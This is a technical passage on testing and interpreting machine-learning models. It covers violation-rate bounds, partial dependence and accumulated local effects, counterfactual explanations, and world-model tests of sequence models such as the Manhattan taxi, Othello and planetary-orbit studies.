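Well-chosen questions are good for finding faults, but they do not show how common the faults are. To estimate that, testers need random queries from a distribution they have specified. If the true violation rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent queries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With no violations in 300 queries, the bound is 0.99%, and a single violation would raise it to about 1.6%. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29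 queries with no violations, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The bound applies only to the distribution the queries came from. Suppose a model gives wrong answers for every patient over 90, and these patients make up 0.5% of a hospital's records. A test of 300 random records has a 22% chance of including none of them. In a nursing home where half the residents are over 90, the same model would be wrong half the time.

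In responsiveness verification, a method from 2025, the tester specifies which inputs can change, in which direction and how far, and which must change together. A program then draws random changes that obey these rules and estimates how often the prediction reaches a chosen target.

Its developers applied it to models that predict whether people leaving prison in New York will be rearrested within three years. They allowed the number of prior arrests to fall, even to zero, and participation in education or treatment programmes to rise, but kept age and sentence length fixed. If prior arrests fell to zero, the counts of felonies and misdemeanours had to as well. For 17.3% of the people predicted to be rearrested, practically no permitted change altered the prediction. Letting age at release or the record of drug abuse vary made more of these predictions changeable than relaxing any other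 restriction did, which suggests that the model was relying on those facts and not on criminal history.

### When the specification is wrong

Such a test is only as reliable as its expected answer and its list of changes. The same developers looked for a model that could detect automated Twitter accounts and was hard to fool. Using a simplified mathematical description of what an account's owner could change, they chose a model that appeared impossible to game. Under the exact description, owners could have gamed 57% of its bot verdicts.

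Experts can also be wrong about the expected answer, which leads to false alarms. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave four weather models perfect data for one variable, such as temperature, and checked whether the models' estimates of the other variables improved. Scientists had assumed for decades that this method mostly fails in the tropics, but it worked there for two of the models, in line with a 1969 prediction that had fallen out of favour. A tester who had used the conventional view as the expected answer would have marked those two models as faulty.

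The usual reply is to repeat the test under several plausible specifications. The developers of responsiveness verification did this for a score that the UK has used since 2018 to allocate livers for transplant. The score falls as predicted survival without a transplant rises. Getting cancer should not raise that prediction, but it can, because the score uses separate formulas for patients with and without cancer.

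They simulated 1,000 patients and gave them cancer in three ways: by changing only the cancer entries, by also varying laboratory results at random, and by letting cancer cause kidney trouble or a hospital stay. Predicted survival rose for about 10% of patients aged 40 to 59 when laboratory results varied at random, and for more than 50% in the other two versions. The exact rates deserve some caution because the developers drew only 30 changes per patient. They aimed to show that the score gave the expected answer less than 1% of the time for a given patient, but by the formula above, 30 changes cannot bring the bound below 9.5%. All three versions also assume that cancer does not lengthen life. Repeating the test cannot correct a shared assumption, although this one is hard to dispute.

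## Changing the inputs

The easiest what-if test is to change an input and run the model again. This requires no access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor can do it as well as the builders can. The result can be a curve for one case, an average curve for many cases, or the smallest change that reverses a decision. Each can mislead when the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data.

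Suppose a lender's model estimates the log-odds that an applicant will repay a loan:

log-odds = −4 + 0.1 × income − 0.5 × debts

The model uses income in thousands of pounds and the number of debts. The probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%. The lender approves anyone at or above 50%. An applicant with an income of 30 and one debt has log-odds of −4 + 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, or a probability of 18%, so the lender rejects the application.

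### Individual curves and partial dependence

An individual what-if curve shows what the model would output for one case if one input were different. The tester picks a range of values v for input j, substitutes each into case i, leaves the case's other inputs alone, and runs the model:

c_i(v) = f(v, other inputs of case i)

For the rejected applicant, the curve for income rises from 18% at 30 to 50% at 45 and 82% at 60. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues named curves like this individual conditional expectation plots in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013).

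Partial dependence is the average of the individual curves over all n cases:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other inputs of case i)

If the lender's only other applicant has three debts, that person's probabilities at the same three incomes are 8%, 27% and 62%. The partial dependence, which is the model's average output if everyone had a given income, is therefore 13%, 38% and 72%. The average output for people who actually earn that much may be different, because they may also have fewer debts. The curve also doesn't show how a pay rise would affect anyone's ability to repay, just as a well-known model's low risk scores for pneumonia patients with asthma did not mean that asthma protected them.

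An average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that, apart from noise and one minor term, was −5x₂ when x₃ was negative and +5x₂ otherwise, with an even chance of either. Half the individual curves should then have a slope of −5 and half a slope of +5, so the partial dependence, which is their average, should have a slope of 0. A model fitted to 1,000 simulated cases had a nearly flat partial dependence curve for x₂, while its individual curves split into a rising group and a falling group. The flat curve is correct as an average, but it does not show that the model ignores x₂.

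The same thing happened with real clinical trial data. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model to 156 patients with depression who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment did not change the predicted symptoms on average, but it changed individual patients' predictions by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard depression scale, which is enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

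A flexible model can produce patterns like this by accident. To check, Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone, fitted models to those data, and hid the real plot among the simulated ones. A viewer who cannot tell the plots apart has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one out of 20. The researchers report that the real plot was clearly identifiable, but the test would be more convincing with viewers who had never seen it.

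If an input's effect does not depend on the other inputs, the individual curves are parallel. Whether they are parallel also depends on the scale. The loan model's curves for income are parallel in log-odds, where each has a slope of 0.1, but not in probabilities. *Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, plots a model's predictions of creditworthiness against the size of the loan, using German credit data. The curves are roughly parallel, falling until the loan reaches about 10,000 and then levelling off. The chapter recommends always plotting the individual curves together with the average. This also helps a tester who has written down an expected answer, such as that a higher income should never lower the probability of repayment, because the average may rise throughout even when a few applicants' curves fall.

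### The smallest change that flips a decision

The rejected applicant may want to know what would have to be different for the lender to say yes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed answering with statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered case x′ that minimises

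λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a case from the median, and adding up the results. Inputs that vary a lot between people can then change more for the same increase in d, and the search tends to alter only a few inputs.

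For the loan, let f be the log-odds and y′ = 0, and suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 1 for debts. Raising income by 10 and clearing the debt each count as a change of size 1, but the first adds 1 to the log-odds and the second adds only 0.5, so the search changes income. If it raises income by 10u, it minimises λ(u − 1.5)² + u, which gives u = 1.5 − 1/(2λ) when λ is above 1/3. With λ = 1, the new income is 40, and the lender would still refuse the loan. The new income is 44.5 with λ = 10 and 44.95 with λ = 100. It approaches 45, where the odds are even, as λ grows, so the program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target.

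Clearing the debt alone would raise the log-odds to −1, a probability of 27%, so the lender would still reject the application. Clearing it and raising income to 40 would be enough, but the distance is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 1.5 for raising income alone to 45. If incomes varied less, with a median absolute deviation of 4, the distance would be 3.75 for raising income alone and 3.5 for the combination. The search would then return the combination, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

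Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance can matter. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For a white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they looked for input changes that would lower the prediction to the average. When they used unscaled squared distances and held race to one of its two codes, the result included an impossible grade average of −1.6. Scaling each input by its spread gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. The distance they recommend changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

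The search also showed that the network relied on race. For both Black students in the example, the answer included changing their race to white, whichever distance measure the researchers used. An answer that left race unchanged would not show that race was irrelevant, because the search reports only the smallest change that alters the output.

A ranking of inputs by importance does not answer the applicant's question either. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, point out that an input can have a large effect on a prediction and none on the decision. For example, clearing the loan applicant's debt adds nine percentage points to the probability but doesn't lead to approval. They define an explanation as a set of inputs whose removal would change the decision, when removing only part of the set would not. In one of their credit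 cases, removing either the loan amount or the annual income alone would have led to approval. So would removing both the upper and lower ends of the applicant's credit-score range, but not just one of them.

### Two thermometers that always agree

Changing one input and keeping the rest can create a case that never occurs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They have always agreed in the data, with every reading equally likely. The true answer is x₁, and the fitted model is

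f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)²

Since x₁ = x₂ in all the data, the second term is always zero and the held-out error is zero too. But partial dependence sets x₁ to v and averages over every observed x₂, including those far from v. The average squared distance between v and x₂ is (v − ½)² + 1/12, so

PD(v) = v + 10(v − ½)² + 10/12

| Value of x₁ | Model's output on real cases | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects, starting from 0 |
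|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.33 | 1 |

The partial dependence curve is U-shaped, although the model's output on real cases is a straight line. The U comes entirely from pairs of readings that disagree, and such pairs do not occur in the data.

The meaning of the U depends on how the two readings were made. If a clerk entered the same reading twice, the two inputs can never differ, and the U is an artefact of the method. If the readings came from two thermometers, one could break. When the true reading is 0.5 and the second thermometer drops to 0, the model outputs 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 3, three times the highest value in the data. The U is then a warning about a real fault that the held-out score could not detect. The curve is the same in both cases, so the tester has to find out which one applies.

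In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated two nearly equal inputs and an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise, then fitted neural networks to 50 such datasets of 200 cases each. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as possible given the noise. Yet on many of the datasets, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be much help in understanding the true effects.

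### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, asks how the output responds to small changes in an input among cases that already have about that value. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the range of input j into K intervals, with edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
2. For each case in interval k, run the model with input j at the upper edge and again at the lower edge, keeping the case's other inputs, and take the difference.
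3. Average the differences over the n_k cases in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one containing v.

ALE(v) = Σ_k (1/n_k) × Σ_i [f(z_k, other inputs of case i) − f(z_(k−1), other inputs of case i)]

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum over the cases in interval k. Subtracting a constant then centres the curve on zero. For the thermometers, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is 1 + 20(x₁ − x₂), which equals 1 wherever the readings agree. Accumulating these slopes gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

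The accumulated local effects of x₂, the second thermometer, are correctly flat, because taking differences within each case removes the contribution of x₁. Averaging the model's output over the cases near v would be simpler and would also stay near the data, but that average also rises with a slope of 1, because x₁ rises along with x₂. Accumulated local effects run the model twice per case, while partial dependence runs it once per case for every value on the curve, which is 25 times as many runs for a curve with 50 values.

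When inputs are this closely tied, computing accumulated local effects still requires small steps outside the data. The model x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) gives the same output as f on every real case, but its accumulated local effects have a slope of 6 for x₁ and −5 for x₂. No amount of data in which the thermometers agree could show which slopes are right. Short steps also miss faults far from the data. The straight line for f doesn't show what happens when a thermometer breaks, so an auditor worried about this should run the model on the readings a broken thermometer would give.

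When inputs interact strongly, neither the partial dependence curve nor the accumulated local effects curve is enough on its own. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both inputs follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of ρ. Partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, while the accumulated local effects are ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. Apley doubts that either curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the joint effect of the two inputs.

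Both curves are also estimates from limited data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) found that accumulated local effects are particularly sensitive to sample size. Each step uses only the cases in one interval, or about 20 cases when 1,000 are divided into 50 intervals. In the paper's simulations, computing the curves from training data added negligible bias, although held-out data is cleaner in theory, and having more cases mattered more. Averaging curves from several cross-validation fits reduced the error further, especially for models that overfit.

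### Checking whether a curve has left the data

A simple check is to mark each individual curve at the input value the case actually had. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicted tasters' ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH increased and then began to rise. None of these wines had a pH in the range where the curve rose, so the rise was an extrapolation, probably caused by the pattern among stronger wines.

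*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which offers guidance for clinical researchers, is stricter and advises against using partial dependence at all when inputs are highly correlated. Following this advice would avoid the artefact, but in the thermometer example it would also remove the warning.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a numerical check that adds up the partial dependence curves of all the inputs to make a new predictor and tests whether multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient improves it. If the inputs are independent, the coefficients can't improve the predictor. For the thermometers, the curves are v + 10(v − ½)² and 10(v − ½)², apart from constants. Their sum matches the model's output on real cases poorly, but the first curve minus the second matches it exactly, so the best coefficients are 1 and −1.

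In the paper's simulations, the improvement was about 1% to 2% when the correlation between inputs was 0.30, and 4% to 59% when it was 0.85. Because the range is so wide, a small improvement does not prove that a curve is sound. Models built from decision trees may show less distortion because their outputs cannot go beyond the values they learned from the data, but the paper did not test this explanation directly.

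Another recent method, *NObSP* (2026), uses projections to split a neural network's output into a separate function for each input, so it doesn't average over unlikely combinations of inputs.

### Shuffling an input

Breiman measures a variable's importance by shuffling its values among the cases. This method has the same weakness as partial dependence. In the thermometer example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 6.67, which is 80 times the variance of the true answer. That makes x₂ look essential, although a model refitted without it could predict perfectly from x₁.

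In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) called for an end to methods that shuffle inputs when those inputs depend on each other. They give the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy means asking the model for predictions about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. They later revised the argument with Zhou.

In a test on simulated data with ten inputs and known coefficients, the first five inputs had equal effects, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks fitted to 2,000 cases ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. When all the inputs were independent, the rankings were correct. A linear model ranked the inputs correctly in both conditions because the true relationship was linear, so the model extrapolated well. A forest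 can't do this, because when a query combines a high value of one correlated input with a low value of the other, each tree averages training cases from one end of the data or the other.

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives to ordinary shuffling. One draws new values for the input from the range plausible given the other inputs. Others remove or shuffle the input and then refit the model. These methods largely agreed in the simulations. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they refitted the model.

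The replacements also have drawbacks. They require either another fitted model or a good estimate of how the inputs depend on each other, and they give correlated inputs less credit. Removing either thermometer and refitting does no harm, so both would get a score of zero, even though removing both would leave the model with nothing to predict from. Hooker and Mentch therefore suggest removing pairs of inputs together. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) instead builds importance scores from Apley's curves.

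I think the case against shuffling is strong when we want to know which inputs carry information about the outcome, but weaker when we want to know about the model already in use. Refitting produces a different model, so we can only find out what the original would do if a thermometer failed by querying it.

### Flips that no training case supports

A flip search is also prone to producing inputs unlike those in the data, because the smallest change that flips the output may be unrealistic. Suppose the thermometer model triggers an alarm at an output of 0.5, and both readings are 0.4. The search can reach 0.5 by raising x₁ alone to about 0.46, since 0.46 + 10 × 0.06² is roughly 0.5. In real cases, the alarm sounds only when both readings reach 0.5.

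Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a severe form of this problem. They call a flip justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the new class without crossing a decision boundary. An unjustified flip lies in an isolated pocket that the model assigns to the new class but that contains no such case. In one of their examples, a small random forest had a pocket like this even though it was 98% accurate on held-out data.

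They searched for such pockets around each test case in four datasets. Depending on the data and the model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified flip nearby. Unjustified flips were usually a minority of the flips near a case. In the reoffending data, where 81% of cases had at least one, they made up an average of 27% of nearby flips. The researchers then ran three published search methods on the cases at greatest risk, and between 63% and 100% of the answers were justified. So the methods often found a justified flip, but they had no way to distinguish it from an unjustified one. Some models, including logistic regressions like the loan model, have no isolated pockets by design.

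Being connected to a training case is a weaker requirement than being close to one. No training case has thermometer readings that disagree, yet the thermometer flip passes the connection test, because the output stays at or above 0.5 along the entire straight path to a real case with both readings at 0.6.

More recent methods restrict the search to regions where there are data. *ACE* (2025) discards candidates whose surroundings are much sparser than those of their nearest neighbours. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) requires candidates to be in a region where cases of the new class are common, arguing that density alone is not enough because the nearby cases may belong to the original class. A stricter threshold makes other models more likely to agree with the changed prediction, but it may require a larger change to the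 inputs or leave no valid candidate. In the thermometer example, restricting the search to regions with data would force both readings up to 0.5, a total change of 0.2 instead of 0.06.

*CounterFlow* (2026) sets a similar requirement for images and uses a generative model to produce plausible candidates. The requirement is especially important for images because changes that people can barely see are often enough to change a classifier's prediction. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested that such altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones.

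These filters rely on an estimate of where the data lie, and Hooker and Mentch warn that such estimates will probably be inaccurate when there are many inputs. Whether to use a filter depends on who is asking. A filter makes sense for a loan applicant, who has no use for advice that no real person could follow. An auditor looking for faults can run the search with and without the filter, then ask someone who knows the instruments whether the flips that appear only without it could occur.

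## Testing whether a model treats equivalent situations alike

A tester can also keep the state the same and change almost everything else in a model's input, for example by swapping one taxi route for another that ends at the same corner. The model should allow the same next turns after either route.

The test is for sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next symbol from the symbols so far. It works where testers know every state and every legal move between states, as they do for street maps and many board games. A model that has learned such a system should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

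The second requirement rests on a theorem that Myhill and Nerode proved in the 1950s. If the list of states contains no duplicates, then for any two states, some continuation is accepted from one but not the other. That continuation may be long, so checking only the next symbol can miss the difference.

### Why one-step accuracy misses the fault

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect-4 to show the problem. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only rule is that players can't drop a disk into a full column, so the state is just the heights of the seven columns.

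Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a model picks a column at random. Each of the seven columns holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states. Every column is a legal choice in those states, so the model would score over 99% on a test of single moves, even though it contains no information about the board.

Two boards can be identical except that the first column has 500 disks on one and 501 on the other. All seven next moves are legal on both. The difference matters only if the players drop 500 more disks into that column, which is legal on the first board and illegal on the second. The random guesser would allow it on both.

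Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model is right about which next moves are legal in every state, it is also right about every continuation, because a continuation is a series of next moves. A model that is right in 99% of states has no such guarantee, and in this game the other 1% contains every state in which the rule matters.

### Compression and distinction

Each of the paper's two measures corresponds to one of the two requirements. Both count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

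Compression compares two histories that reach the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if it allows any continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second. Nobody can check every continuation, so the researchers draw 30 from the model after the first history and test them after the second. They may miss disagreements, so the true score can be lower than the reported one.

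Distinction compares two histories that reach different states. Let D be the set of continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and let B be the shortest ones, which stop at the first move that separates the states. Let D′ and B′ be the corresponding sets for what the model allows. Then

recall = |B ∩ D′| / |B|

precision = |B′ ∩ D| / |B′|

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The random Connect-4 guesser has perfect compression because it allows every move after every history. A tester who used compression alone would pass it, even though its recall is 0.

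### The Manhattan taxi study

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They made three datasets, with 2.9 million shortest routes in the first, 31 million routes that were shortest after they randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic in the second, and 91 million random routes in the third. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each next turn. For each dataset, they analysed the network that did best on held-out routes. This network had 89 million parameters for the shortest routes and 1.5 billion for each of the other two datasets.

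For new pairs of starting points and destinations, the networks produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. A probe trained to read the current intersection from each network's internal representation was also usually right. The networks did worse on the new measures.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
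|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The figures of 100% are rounded, and no network was perfect. The random-route network nearly always separated different situations, but it failed to treat identical situations alike half the time. It scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn, so its predictions for identical situations differed only further along the route.

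Compression is a strict measure, because one disagreement in 30 continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation has 40 turns, the comparison covers 1,200 turns. Disagreeing on about one turn in 1,700 would then produce a score of 0.50, assuming disagreements are independent. The score shows that the network's knowledge of the streets is inexact, but doesn't measure how serious the errors are.

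To examine the errors, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-route network's journeys. Their program kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a journey required one. The map still had many false streets. Some led east although the network treated them as running north-west, and others would need flyovers to cross existing streets. For comparison, the researchers inserted random mistakes into correct journeys at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from those journeys was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were more than occasional slips.

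They also tested whether the faults would matter to a driver. At each turn, they replaced the network's choice, with a set probability, with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
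| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest routes average about 40 symbols, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that almost any detour ruined a route. The random-route network produced mostly valid routes until three turns in four were detours. At that rate, its share of valid routes fell to 51% when the researchers forced the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

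The paper reports a similar contrast for Othello, a game played by placing disks on a 64-square board. It compares two existing networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did well on next moves and on probes for the board position. But the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship network produced a valid game 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the synthetic network.

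Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

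### Legal moves and likely moves

A model can score low for reasons other than a fault. Good players avoid most legal moves, so training on their games does little to teach a network to separate illegal moves from bad ones. Different routes to the same state can also give different information about what comes next. In the taxi data with altered street lengths, the streets a driver has already chosen are evidence about which streets were slow that day. A perfect predictor might correctly give the same turn a probability of 2% after one route and 0.5% after another. With a threshold of 1%, the compression test would count this difference as an error.

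Random routes do not have this problem, because the way a random walker reached a corner does not help predict where it will go next. The score of 0.50 is therefore clearer evidence of a fault than the score of 0.05. The detour results do not depend on the threshold, and they leave little doubt that the networks trained on shortest routes and championship games had learned rules that held only in familiar situations.

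Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test for chess that does not need one. An opponent program plays the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The network fails if the reply it ranks first is ever illegal. They trained 24 networks on six collections of games. All 24 failed the test, although those trained on the larger collections ranked a legal move first 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on held-out games.

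Against a standard network trained on 10 million random games, the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games. An opponent that chose the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in the harder version of the taxi detours, succeeded in only 52% of games, compared with 67% for one that chose moves at random. A network that handles the taxi study's detours may therefore still fail against a stronger opponent. Some of the chess failures, though, occurred simply because many networks became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data.

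A network trained on 16 million human games looked much safer, with the opponent succeeding in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings. When each side first made 30 random legal moves, the opponent succeeded in 86% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because its strong moves kept returning the game to familiar positions.

Other researchers still take one-step accuracy as evidence that a network has learned the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models that predicted single Othello moves almost perfectly and represented the board in similar ways, and took this as support for the idea that such models learn the board. These results call for caution because the championship network also did well on single moves and board probes.

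### Inductive bias probes

The compression and distinction tests evaluate a trained model on its original task. But people often adapt large models to new tasks by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small dataset. Many patterns fit a small dataset equally well, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of them over others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test what a model has learned. If a model has learned that only the board position matters, not the order of moves, then what it learns from one sequence of moves during fine-tuning should also apply to another sequence that reaches the same position.

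Their inductive bias probe, which is a procedure and not a small model like the probes above, works as follows:

1. Choose a theory of the subject that assigns a state to every input.
2. Make many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For Othello, each board gets a label of 0 or 1 at random, and every history that leads to the board gets the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
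4. Run all the copies on the same new inputs.
5. Check how often inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and how often inputs with different states get different ones.

The probe measures whether the copies extrapolate in a way that is consistent with the theory. It does not measure accuracy, because a board that a copy has never seen has no correct label. Vafa and colleagues rescale both results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

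A transformer trained on Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained network given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure the training on Othello had not helped.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned the networks to judge which player had more disks on the board. The transformer that was already trained was right 96% of the time, and the untrained one 75%. A network can therefore score poorly on a probe and still contain a lot of information about the board. The networks seem to have grouped boards partly by which next moves were legal, since their predictions for two different boards were more alike when both boards allowed the same moves. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves, but it merges boards that must be told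 apart for other tasks.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999.

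In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on simple functions of this state and compared their extrapolations with those of a reference model that received the state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

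They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law from the reference model's predictions in all five samples. This shows that the search works, although the reference model had an easier task because it did not have to infer the state from a series of positions.

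A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so no model could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the planet's path. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal the masses. The formula for that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

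A small version of the force test was run on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task, and that these rules fail to generalise. They do not claim that a network could never learn Newton's law. They cite earlier work in which a network with the laws of motion built into its design recovered it, and they consider this approach promising.

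### Changing how the orbit model sees the planets

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to three choices in the original design. The first is how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of adjustable numbers, initially random. The lists for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

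The original network learned the bins' positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to predict each bin's position from the numbers that represent it in the network, they got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. In their small experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

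An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the difficulty to small errors that built up as the network fed its predictions back in, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this second problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave more accurate predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

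Even so, the network did not represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues reduced the number of past positions it received. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse from the network with an R² of about 0.998, but force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough in principle, because predicting the next step with Newton's theory requires only a position and a velocity.

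The network with the longer history also predicted future positions more accurately. A builder choosing by held-out score would therefore have picked the network that fits ellipses rather than the one that represents forces.

This is good evidence that the original design limited what the network learned, but it does not show that the new network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe or the search for a formula. They also gave every simulated planet the same sun, so the pull on each kilogram of a planet depended only on its position, and the network could not learn how the force changes with mass. A quantity can also be readable from a network without the network using it. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing its internal representation and checking how its predictions change.

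### Training the taxi model to keep track of its position

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) also used the random taxi routes in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, but with a different training method. A transformer can look back at any earlier symbol whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't have to keep an up-to-date summary of where it is. Next-latent prediction adds a second training task to encourage it to keep one. A small extra network receives the transformer's final internal representation at one step, together with the next turn, and has to predict the representation at the following step. The extra network is needed only during training.

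Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model did both tasks perfectly, each representation would contain everything in the history that helps predict the future. This does not guarantee good compression, because a representation that stored the entire route would also contain all of that information. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method helps a network treat equivalent routes alike.

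The table compares their results with the original study. All the networks chose legal next turns essentially 100% of the time.

| Study and training task | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
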